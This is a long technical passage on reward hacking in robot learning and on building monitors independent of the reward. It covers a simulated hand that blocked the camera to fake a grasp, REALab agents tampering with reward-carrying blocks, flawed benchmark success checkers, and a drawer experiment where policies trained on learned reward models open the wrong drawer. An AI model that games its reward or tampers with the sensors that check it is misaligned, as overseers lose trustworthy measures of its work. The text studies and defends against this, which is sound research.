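OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced this work, gives the original account of the robot hand that blocked the camera and only appeared to grasp the object. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons throughout training keeps a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That works if people can recognise the exploit in a clip, but here the clip was misleading, so new comparisons would have repeated the mistake. Christiano and colleagues also allow for human error by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random. But the misleading view pushed people's answers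 in one direction, so these errors would not cancel out over many comparisons as random ones tend to.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture as depth cues, which improved the signal that the reward already used. The force between each finger and the object would have been an independent measurement, because it stays at zero while the hand only hovers in front of the object. The brick rule, which requires 1 newton from each of two fingers, would therefore have exposed the false grasp. A wrist sensor would be a poor substitute, because a hand leaning on the table also loads the wrist.

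Whether a quantity is independent depends on how it is measured. The distance from hand to object would expose the false grasp if it came from the simulator state. On a real robot, software might estimate that distance from the same camera image that people judged, and the estimate could then be wrong for the same reason as their judgements. A second camera can be independent enough. A side view would show the gap between hand and object, and a policy trained on judgements of the front view earns no extra reward by hiding the gap from the side camera.

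Even exact simulator readings can share a source of error. Song and colleagues cite SimuGuard, a 2026 audit that traced faulty contacts in one benchmark to a single constant in the physics engine. That fault would affect both a monitor and a success checker that read contacts from the simulator, however different their rules were.

### Robots that can disturb the sensors

The hand blocked the view without affecting the camera, but a robot might also knock a camera, cover a marker or press on a force sensor. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave an early description of this problem, which they call tampering, in *REALab*. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that no action can affect. They removed that channel and stored the reward in the positions of blocks that the agent could pick up. The agent was a simulated character that collected apples in a 3D world.

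The reward was the distance between two blocks along one axis. Suppose the base block starts at position 0. To record a reward of 1, the program puts the other block at position 1. If the agent drags that block to position 5, the agent reads a reward of 5 until the program records the next reward and repositions the block. If the agent drags the base block to −10, it reads a reward of 1 as 1 − (−10) = 11. Every later reward is also 10 too high, because the program still places the other block relative to the base's original position.

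An agent trained on this reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations left the blocks alone, even though it also received the demonstrated actions through a block. A third agent, trained on advice about the value of each action, collected apples until it came near a block, then picked up the block. These observations come from one simple task and include no rates, so they show that tampering can arise but not how common it is.

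Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by comparing the value the program wrote with the value it later read. They admit that this cannot distinguish active tampering from accidental damage, so they recommend comparing the agent's corruption and task performance with a baseline agent's.

On a real robot, nobody knows the cube's true position, so the monitor has no recorded value to compare with. It can instead check a known reference, such as a marker bolted to the table, which should always appear in the same place. If the marker seems to move or disappears, something has shifted or covered the camera, and the monitor should record the rollout as unknown instead of passing it.

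Kumar and colleagues treat isolating the feedback as a computer security problem, and note that real robots often work in an area physically separate from the machines that calculate their rewards. This protects the computers, but the cameras and fingertip sensors still have to be where the robot works. They also argue that tampering is harder to avoid when the task requires the agent to interact with whatever produces the feedback. Fingertip sensors are an example. They would expose the false grasp, but they can also read 1 newton each when two fingers press against each other with no object between them. In a simulator, the contact list shows what each finger is touching. On a real gripper, the monitor could also check whether the gap between the fingers matches the width of the object.

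### Authorship

The flipped Lego brick shows why the monitor's rules should not come from the reward code. That reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face, and someone who wrote a monitor by reading its code might do the same, so the monitor would accept the flip. They would be more likely to check whether the whole brick had left the table if they started from "pick up the brick". Song and colleagues follow the same principle when they have a language model describe the task from the instruction alone before describing what the checker's code accepts.

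If one language model writes both the reward and the monitor, both could contain the same misreading of the instruction, even if neither is copied from the other. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes two systems, Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, in which a model writes constraints for a robot task. Code-as-Monitor tests whether the generated code runs, but neither system checks the constraints against what the task requires.

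Separate authors do not help where the instruction leaves something out. Two careful people could each have accepted the humanoid that leaned on its package, because the short instruction did not specify a body part. As a precaution, designers can have two people write rules separately and run both sets on the same rollouts. Where the verdicts differ, either one set has a mistake or the instruction is ambiguous, and the designers can settle which. Mistakes that both people make will still go unnoticed.

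### Use: the task metric in automated reward design

A check that is not part of the reward can still influence the final policy. The reward that led the humanoid to throw its package came from the method in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). A language model received a task description and the environment's source code, without any existing reward code, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The program trained a policy on each candidate and scored the policies with a task metric $F$, which was success or failure on 20 of the 29 tasks. The language model then received the best candidate, its score and a summary of the training, and wrote another 16. Five rounds in each of five independent runs produced 400 candidates per task. To measure how well a final reward performed, Ma and colleagues trained five policies on it and averaged the highest value of $F$ that each one reached at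 any checkpoint.

The policies never trained directly on $F$, but the search used $F$ to select the reward and the checkpoint, and the published result was also an $F$ score. Wan and colleagues point out that this has an advantage, because ranking candidates by the task metric checks the generated code against what the task requires. If a policy can collect a candidate reward without doing the task, its $F$ score should be low and the search should drop that candidate. But this protection depends on $F$ being right, and nothing else in the search tests $F$.

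Suppose candidate A produces a policy that does the task in 60% of rollouts and never receives false credit, while candidate B produces one that does the task in 40% and receives false credit in another 30%. $F$ is 60% for A and 70% for B, so the search keeps B and prompts the language model to improve on it. The search can therefore favour false successes even though no policy trains on $F$.

In their survey, Wan and colleagues distinguish ranking from training. A ranking can tolerate some average error because the candidates are generated without access to the score, whereas training searches for high-scoring inputs and can find rare errors. Eureka ranks candidates, but after the first round it generates them using feedback based on $F$, so its search can build on an error in $F$ much as training would.

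The pattern persists in newer systems. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested on 17 simulated tasks, replaces Eureka's rounds with a tree search in which each node is a reward function and the search favours branches with high $F$. It adds a second score, a language model's estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This score gives little protection against an error in $F$, because the language model estimates it from the reward without checking the resulting behaviour, and the score's weight shrinks as the search goes on.

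A separate monitor would measure how often the selected policy did the task in the intended way. In the example it could reveal that B completes the task in 40% of rollouts, not 70%. Wan and colleagues propose a related measure for checks that supply a training reward, and it suits a selection metric too. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the gain from the first to the last checkpoint according to the check that training used. Let $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ be the gain between the same two checkpoints according to a panel of checks that training did not use. The share of the gain that the panel confirms is then

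$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

If the success rate rises from 20% to 80% while the share of tasks the monitor counts as completed rises from 20% to 50%, the ratio of the monitor's gain to the success-rate gain is 30/60, or 0.5. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing both gains along with the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the success-rate gain is small.

If the developers choose policy A over policy B because of the monitor, they may well get a better policy. But because they used the monitor to select A, A's result on the monitor is weaker evidence than before. To evaluate A, they would need monitor rules they had not used in the selection, or a different check.

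### Why shared errors matter more than accuracy

Independence is a matter of degree, because even a carefully separated monitor may use the same simulator as the success checker or depend on the same ambiguous instruction. It should be judged by how often the monitor fails on the same rollouts as the check it is meant to test.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of hacks. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their errors are identical, they jointly miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. For 1,000 hacks, the expected counts are:

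| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both checks catch the hack | 810 | 900 |
| Only one check catches it | 180 | 0 |
| Both checks miss it | 10 | 100 |

The identical checks never disagree, which could make them look more reliable to someone who does not know the true number of hacks. In general, if the checks miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the hacks and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

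$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When both shares are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% rate for independent errors.

A less accurate monitor can be the better addition if its misses overlap less with those of the existing check. Suppose the existing check misses 10% of hacks. Adding a monitor that misses only 5%, all of them hacks that the existing check also misses, leaves 5% undetected. Adding one that misses 20% independently of the existing check leaves only 2%. The monitor's miss rate should therefore be measured on hacks that the reward or the success checker already credits. A good score on an ordinary test set may be weak evidence of how well the monitor detects those hacks, which optimisation makes more common.

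The drawer experiment shows how an overall accuracy figure can hide this. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer, the image-scoring model that supplied the reward, scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.850 on the initial policy's rollouts, where guessing would give 0.5. When the failure was one in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the probability was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

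$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. That happened in 14.1% of all rollouts, while 68.7% failed in other ways, so $\lambda$ is about 0.17. Robometer separated successes from those other failures with a probability of about 0.91, and because such failures were far more numerous, they kept the average high.

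Checking Robometer with another learned reward model that scores images would have given false reassurance. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.32 over all rollouts. RoboReward-8B, a second model of this kind, averaged 0.95 for both, compared with 0.79 overall. Neither model clearly distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one, so the panel that Wan and colleagues propose would need members whose errors have different causes. Measuring how far each drawer has moved shows directly which one the robot moved.

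Combining several copies of one model has the same limitation. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several reward networks, each fitted to a different resample of the same human comparisons. Averaging can reduce random fitting errors, but if people consistently mistake a blocked view for a grasp, all the networks can learn that mistake.

### A procedure for keeping the monitor separate

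1. Fix the rules before training. Someone who has not read the reward code should write them from the task instruction and ask the designers about anything it leaves open. After testing the rules on demonstrations and on rollouts from the initial policy, the team saves a dated copy, including every numerical limit. If someone later adds a rule for a trick seen in the trained policy, the report should give its results separately from those of the original rules.

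2. Log raw traces. For every step, the log should contain the poses of the objects and the robot's parts, each pair of bodies in contact, the force between them, the measured gripper opening and the time. The reward and the success flag belong in a separate file that uses the same rollout numbers. If a rule later proves wrong, anyone with the traces can apply a corrected version without running the robot again, which a log of yes-or-no verdicts would not allow.

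3. Run the monitor as a read-only observer. The simplest way is to apply it to copies of the logs after training and checkpoint selection have finished. If it runs live, as the repaired checkers of Song and colleagues did, it must not change the simulator state, end a rollout or write its verdicts where the training program can read them.

4. Publish the monitor's verdicts beside the success rate, for all the rollouts behind that rate. The report should count disagreements in both directions, because they can cancel out. Suppose the checker credits 50 of 100 rollouts, and the monitor rejects 8 of those but accepts 6 that the checker rejected. The two success rates are 50% and 48%, yet 14 verdicts differ. The monitor's own error rate belongs in the report too. Wan and colleagues found that researchers seldom publish such rates, but they cite one tool that does. Provael, which tests whether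 attacks can make a robot behave unsafely, prints its rule's false-alarm rate beside its results. For the one policy measured so far, the rule flagged 2 of 50 rollouts in which there had been no attack.

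## What independent checks have found in simulated benchmarks

Developers compare policies on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks. A flaw in a benchmark's success checker affects every policy scored with it, so benchmarks are a good place to try independent checks. Several of the cases described above come from an audit by Song and colleagues of three benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0 (tasks for two robot arms), RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo (simulated tasks paired with real ones). An expert demonstration that passes a checker shows only that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task. Their method, SimAudit, therefore tests checkers on situations that the expert never reaches.

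### How SimAudit finds faulty checkers

SimAudit has four stages, named *read*, *guess*, *stage* and *review*. In the *read* stage, a language model receives the task's instructions, the checker's code and, if the benchmark has one, the program that produces the expert demonstrations. It describes the task, then the code.

In the *guess* stage, the model compares the two descriptions and proposes up to four states that the checker might misjudge. For each, it predicts the checker's verdict and identifies the line of code responsible. The audit covered 142 tasks, and the model proposed the maximum of four states for every task, 568 in total.

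In the *stage* step, the model writes a short program meant to produce the proposed state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible. The benchmark's checker then evaluates the outcome, and its result matched the prediction in 183 of the 568 cases.

A matching verdict does not establish a defect, because the model that made the prediction also wrote the program that tested it. The program might have put an object below the table top, for example. In the *review* stage, SimAudit therefore reruns each matching case with cameras, and a separate vision-language model judges the pictures. This reviewer is given the instruction and the checker's verdict at each picture but not the code, so it cannot adopt the checker's reasoning. On RoboTwin, 91 cases reached this stage. The reviewer rejected 37 because the state could arise only by teleporting an object, 19 because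 the claim was wrong and 3 because the pictures did not show the claimed state. One more repeated a known defect, leaving 31.

Across the three benchmarks, 61 defects in 49 tasks survived the review. Because the pipeline relies on language and vision models throughout, Song and colleagues had two people independently examine every reported defect, and both confirmed all 61. The two also found no real defects in 50 randomly chosen cases that the reviewer had rejected, though this is still compatible with about five missed defects among the roughly 120 rejected cases. Neither check can reveal defects that the model never proposed, so 61 is best read as a minimum. The search averaged $0.78 in model calls and 18 minutes per task, so repeating it with more proposals would take little money or time.

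### The causes of the 61 defects

Song and colleagues assigned each defect one main cause:

| Cause | What the checker does | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing condition | omits something the instruction requires | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Proxy signal | reads an indirect sign instead of the physical state | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Unstated requirement | demands something the instruction does not | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
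| Loose geometry | accepts too large a region | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Transient success | accepts a condition that holds only briefly | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **All defects** | | **31** | **18** | **12** | **61** |
| False successes | | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| False rejections | | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |

Many tasks in RoboCasa365 share a few placement tests that check only contact and horizontal distance, so some failed placements pass. A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it, and a mug standing upside down under the spout counts as ready for coffee. RoboDojo's checkers mostly make the opposite error and reject successful attempts. One rejects a digit 8 that the robot has rotated by half a turn, although it looks the same either way.

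A policy can exploit only the false successes. A false rejection can still distort training, because a policy rewarded by that checker would have to learn which way round to put the 8. This would be wasted effort rather than reward hacking.

The proxy signals in RoboTwin arise because its checkers use the last opening the policy commanded to decide whether a gripper is open. A value above 0.8 counts as a release and a value below 0.2 as a grasp. The mouse held above its stand received credit because the checker returned success one physics step after the command to open, before the fingers had moved. The same design also causes false rejections. If a robot stands a cup on its coaster and withdraws its arm, but the commanded opening is 0.7, the checker never gives credit.

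Ten of the RoboTwin defects are successes recorded while the robot still held the object. Song and colleagues let these test runs continue with the gripper commanded open, and in all ten the object ended up in the right place, usually after dropping a few centimetres. If a policy goes on to release the object properly, the checker has only recorded the success early. But a policy trained on the mouse checker would not be rewarded for lowering the mouse before opening the gripper, and the benchmark's recording would end before showing what happened to the mouse.

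### Repairing the checkers and re-scoring policies

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers in a fixed order, because a condition is only as reliable as the measurement behind it:

1. Measure the physical state. The force on the gripper's links replaces the commanded opening.
2. Match the conditions to the instruction. The bottle task gains a test for shaking, and a task that only asks the robot to pick up two bottles loses the requirement to bring them to the centre of the table.
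3. Require the repaired conditions to hold for one second.

The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations, so the repairs did not make the tasks too hard for the expert's approach. The states that had exposed the defects serve as a second test. Neither test shows how the repaired checkers classify correct but unusual rollouts, where the original checkers had made errors.

The audit used constructed states, so it could not show how often real policies reach them. To measure that, Song and colleagues scored the same rollouts of publicly available policies with both sets of checkers. The last two columns below convert their figures into shares of all rollouts.

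| Policy | Original success (%) | Repaired success (%) | False successes (% of rollouts) | False rejections (% of rollouts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **RoboTwin 2.0, all 50 tasks** | | | | |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Evo-1 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| X-VLA | 64.9 | 61.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| **RoboCasa365, 13 tasks with defects** | | | | |
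| GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2 | 38.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, 30% of training data | 37.7 | 33.8 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| REKI-2B | 29.8 | 28.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| **RoboDojo, 11 tasks with defects** | | | | |
| Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
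| StarVLA (QwenPI) | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| StarVLA (QwenOFT) | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

Re-scoring changed no verdicts for two other policies on RoboCasa365, π0.5 and π0. The largest disagreement was for VPP, with 10 of 110 rollouts (9.1%), all of them false rejections. False successes never exceeded 4.8% of any policy's rollouts. On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, these shares overstate the effect on the whole benchmark, because the re-scoring covered only tasks with a known defect. The policies kept their order on all three benchmarks, although VPP's gap behind Rex-M1 narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9.

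The number of defects with a given cause was a poor guide to how often policies ran into it. Across the five RoboTwin policies, the repairs removed 175 false successes. Of these, 92 came from three tasks in which the robot has to press a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler. The simulator can list a contact point between two bodies that are still up to 2 cm apart, and the checkers accepted it. A monitor that relied only on the contact list would make the same mistake, so it also needs to check the gap or the force. Another 50 were successes that did not last, such as a phone that tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand. The commanded gripper opening accounted for only 15, probably because the rollouts continued past the first accepted state and most robots then let go.

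The flawed bell checker affected some policies' scores far more than others. When the repaired checker scored the task, LingBot-VA kept all its successes, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and π0.5 lost all its successes.

These results do not show that X-VLA or π0.5 had learned to exploit the bell checker. A policy might stop above the bell simply because it misjudges the distance. Song and colleagues tested finished policies, did not train any on the checkers, and had no earlier versions to compare with. A checker that accepts a near miss does create an opportunity for reward hacking, because training on its output would reward a policy for stopping short.

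### Successes before the robot moves

Some false successes occur without the robot doing anything. In the workshop paper *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) evaluated small policies on a task in which a robot arm has 15 seconds to move a box into a circle on a table. In 5 of the 200 scenes, the box starts directly above the goal, and the benchmark recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds. Pictures from one of these scenes show both arms standing still.

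A policy that did nothing would therefore score 2.5%. That would hardly matter for a good policy, but these policies were trained on only about 100 demonstrations. In six of the nine evaluations, the policy succeeded only in those five scenes. In a seventh, counting them raised the success rate from 2.6% to 5%.

Kshirsagar and Rypkema excluded any success recorded in under one second and reported results on the other 195 scenes. The cut-off is safe here because the same five scenes triggered it in every evaluation, regardless of policy. On another task, a fast policy might legitimately succeed within a second. They also watched the recording of every claimed success, which is practical when there are only a few.

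In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a more damaging example in RoboCasa. The robot had to carry drinkware from one counter to another, but the program that built the scene could choose the same counter as both the start and the destination. In those scenes, the task was complete before the robot moved. When they excluded them, π0.5's success rate on the task fell from 20% to 0%.

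Running an idle policy on every scene would expose both faults without the need to choose a time limit. In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark task only if an idle policy scored zero on it.

### Physically impossible contacts

RoboARC consists of 90 puzzles for simulated robots, such as unhooking two interlocked claws or guiding a part through a gap barely wider than itself. Language-model agents solve them by writing programs that control the robot. In one of two settings, the agents can read the simulator's code and the success rule, and can try any number of motions. They would therefore have a good chance of discovering whether they could solve a puzzle by forcing one solid part through another.

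This can happen because physics engines let solid bodies overlap slightly. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the depth of overlap in nine of the puzzle families. A solution earns no credit if a part sinks more than 3 mm into another body at any step, or more than 2 mm for a quarter of a second. An overlap of more than 10 mm ends the rollout. Before release, they also ran 46,662 episodes in which they pulled, rammed and threw the parts or searched for motions that would break the simulator.

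The success rule in those nine families includes the depth limit, so every credited solution satisfies it. A separate replay of 250 solved runs is more informative because 99 of them came from seven families with no such limit. The deepest overlap in each run had a median of 0.29 mm and a maximum of 2.13 mm, close to what the benchmark's own reference solutions produce. The runs most likely to contain a shortcut through a solid part are the 87 that were less than a tenth as long as the reference solution, and their median was only 0.12 mm.

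A fixed 3 mm limit on overlap suits some puzzles better than others. One bolt puzzle has a clearance of only 0.075 mm, a fortieth of the limit, and a run that solved it overlapped by 0.44 mm. In a furniture task with deliberately soft dowels, the reference solution overlaps by up to 4.9 mm. It would have failed under the 3 mm limit, but the furniture tasks have separate rules.

Impossible contacts can also make a rollout fail when the robot did everything right. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe LingBot-VA putting a can in a basket and letting go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

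Their monitor, SimuGuard, detects such events from the motion and contacts of each body at every physics step. It looks for an object that changes speed abruptly just after a contact, then discards the cases that gravity or a push from the robot can explain. To rule out gravity, it compares the object's peak speed $v$ with the speed it would reach by falling through the same height $\Delta z$, and keeps the event only if

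$$v > 1.5\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$$

A can that has dropped 10 cm would reach 1.4 m/s in free fall, so SimuGuard flags it only above 2.1 m/s.

SimuGuard also records every motor command, so researchers can replay a rollout exactly and then repeat it with one simulation setting changed. Zhou and colleagues used this to find the cause. PhysX, RoboTwin's physics engine, calculated that the can was about 2 cm inside the basket wall when the two were not touching. It then removed the supposed overlap in a single 4-millisecond step. Moving the can 21.5 mm in that time requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

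The false overlap came from a single constant. When PhysX 5.3.1 calculates the distance between two shapes, it treats a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ as having no area if

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

with lengths in metres. This covers triangles of up to about 1.7 square centimetres, which includes small pieces of a thin basket wall. PhysX 5.4.0 uses $2^{-46}$, or about 0.06 square millimetres. The old constant reproduced all 20 of the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced, and the new one produced none. With the new constant, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts on five container tasks, compared with 89 under the old one.

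The same ejections occurred in 16 of the 22 failed demonstrations by RoboTwin's scripted expert on the can task. The expert is a fixed program, so learning cannot explain them. Ejections can also help a policy, because a can may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed the actions from LingBot-VA's 19 successful rollouts that contained an ejection, but with the ejection slowed down, and 10 of them failed. Some of the original successes may have depended on the fault, although the replays may also have failed because the recorded actions did not suit the slower motion.

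The detector worked well on the can task, where five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips to be physically implausible. On RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the flags that people checked were real, so the corrected scores for those benchmarks rely on human review.

### The manual audit of LIBERO and related benchmarks

Chen and colleagues found the counter fault during a wider audit. They had been comparing a policy with faster versions that approximate its calculations, and on some tasks the faster versions scored higher. An approximation adds no new skill, so they suspected the scoring and began the audit. They plotted the paths of the objects and grippers against the region that each checker accepts, and watched video only where a plot looked wrong.

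The audit covered seven benchmarks: LIBERO, its variants LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin, RoboCasa, VLABench and RoboDojo. It identified 22 bugs and four broader design limitations. Only nine of the bugs are mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the checker, the kind of fault SimAudit looks for. Another six corrupt the prompt or the starting scene. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the policy was instructed to turn on the stove, but the checker required the stove to be off. The remaining seven prevent researchers from testing two policies under the same conditions.

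One of the design limitations led the checker to count a clear failure as a success in a task where the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A faster version of the policy knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that the checker accepted. Chen and colleagues measured a fall time of about 250 milliseconds for a bottle dropped into the bin from up to 30 cm above the table. They then added a rule that a gripper holding the bottle must have been directly above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. With this rule, the original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the rates for the three faster versions fell from 26–28% to 22%.

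The original policy therefore moved from last place to first on this task, and similar reversals occurred on several others. Song and colleagues saw no reversals, but they averaged over many tasks and compared policies that were mostly further apart. The way Chen and colleagues chose tasks may also have contributed to the reversals. They looked first at tasks where a faster version led, and some of those leads were probably luck, so where a repair required new rollouts, the original policy would tend to catch up somewhat even if the repair had no effect.

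Rules on position, contact and timing cannot detect some of the faults they found. RoboTwin gives a fan a mass of 10 grams, so a robot can carry it by its edge, and a monitor would correctly report that the robot had carried it to its target. At a more realistic 600 grams, the fan slips out of the same grasp. With the heavier fan, the success rate of the fastest version fell from 61% to 33%, while the original policy's rate fell only from 40% to 38%.

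The two audits also differ in what they repair. Song and colleagues treat the instruction as correct and change the checker, whereas Chen and colleagues sometimes keep the checker and change the instruction. In a task about arranging blocks by size, the checker and the demonstrations agreed on an order that the instruction did not fully state, so Chen and colleagues rewrote the instruction. If a robot had chosen another order, failing it would have been a false rejection under the old instruction but correct given what the designers apparently wanted.

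## Policies trained on flawed rewards, measured from outside

The audits of benchmark checkers scored finished policies, so they cannot show whether training makes false successes more frequent. Luo and colleagues designed the drawer experiment in their 2026 preprint to measure this.

### The drawer experiment

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. It used a diffusion policy, a neural network that refines random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues first trained the policy on demonstrations, without any learned reward. They then fine-tuned it for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

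The reward came from Robometer, a model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built from a vision-language model and trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Given an instruction and some video frames, it estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. The drawer experiment gave Robometer eight frames per rollout and used its estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward.

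Control runs instead rewarded the correct outcome, which was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, up to the 54 mm that counts as success. They started from the same policy and used the same algorithm and number of rollouts. Luo and colleagues ran the initial policy and every final policy on the same 512 random seeds and labelled each rollout from the simulator state.

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and failed by opening the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the average changes after training, in percentage points. Its last column uses the wider count, which includes successes that also opened the upper drawer.

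| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | Any opening of the upper drawer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Correct outcome (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

After training on Robometer, the policy succeeded in about 27% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 25%. The success rate rose steadily during training, so someone tracking only that rate would have missed the wrong-drawer openings.

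The control runs account for 1.6 points of the increase in wrong-drawer failures. The remaining 9.2 points, after rounding, are the effect of using Robometer as the reward (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). The increase was larger in all five Robometer runs (9.2 to 13.5 points) than in any of the five control runs (−0.4 to +4.1 points). Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave a similar result, and the difference across all 16 runs was 8.3 points.

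RoboReward-8B had the same effect in each of its three runs, so the problem is not limited to Robometer. Robometer's published recipe, which combines its progress and success estimates, did no better. That recipe ends a rollout once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Used as a success checker on rollouts from a related set of training runs, this threshold would have accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes.

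The effect was smaller from a second starting policy, which used a different cabinet layout and had already trained on both reward models. Robometer produced 5.3 points more wrong-drawer failures there than the correct outcome did. Luo and colleagues compared the same seeds before and after training to trace where these failures came from. Over five runs, 302 rollouts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training had mostly replaced unproductive attempts with opening a drawer, whether or not it was the right one.

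### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 robot arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They tested the initial policy, three of the Robometer policies and three of the control policies. In each of 120 rounds, they ran the initial policy, one Robometer policy and one control policy in random order, so any gradual change in the equipment should have affected all three equally.

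A trial counted as a success if the middle drawer ended up at least 6 cm open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm past its marked starting position and did not complete the task. The preprint does not report how these distances were measured, or whether the person recording them knew which policy was running. These details could have affected how borderline trials were scored, although the drawers are hard to confuse with each other.

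The initial policy had wrong-drawer failures in 10 of 120 trials (8.3%). This rose to 29 (24.2%) after training on Robometer and to 12 (10.0%) after training on the correct outcome. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the correct outcome. The 14.2-point difference between the two trained policies' wrong-drawer rates has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 25.0 points, so the hardware trials support the direction of the effect better than its size.

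Robometer also scored the real videos incorrectly. For the initial policy, its average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 over all trials.

### Why the usual checks passed

Developers often trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if the success rate rises during training. Robometer met both criteria. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a success above a failure, was 0.850 overall but only 0.539 for wrong-drawer failures.

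With the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures tended to score higher than successes. Across 20,992 rollouts from the initial and trained policies, the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, worse than chance, even though the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues re-scored 3,584 stored rollouts with different instructions to test whether the score depended on which drawer the instruction named. With "open the top drawer", rollouts in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while failures in which it had opened the top drawer instead averaged 0.60. With "pick up the cup", both groups averaged below 0.02. The score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names.

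Robometer's training may explain this. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues included videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress score was zero. If the wrong instruction usually describes a different kind of task, a model can score these examples correctly without distinguishing one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

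Other reward models also give too much credit. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three on videos of real robots that people had already rated. The models ranked pairs of rollouts as people did in 72% to 77% of cases for pick-and-place tasks, but in only 52% to 62% for tasks with tools. Guessing would give 50%. In another video, the robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, and all three models gave high scores even though the lid hit the bowl.

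Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to a shortage of recordings of bad behaviour. But Robometer's training data included many failed attempts, so adding more may not help unless they include the right kind. Tian and colleagues did not train any policies on the three models, so their results show only where reward hacking could arise.

### Which outcomes training makes more frequent

Luo and colleagues explain the drawer result with a simplified account of fine-tuning. Suppose that training finds the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

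$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

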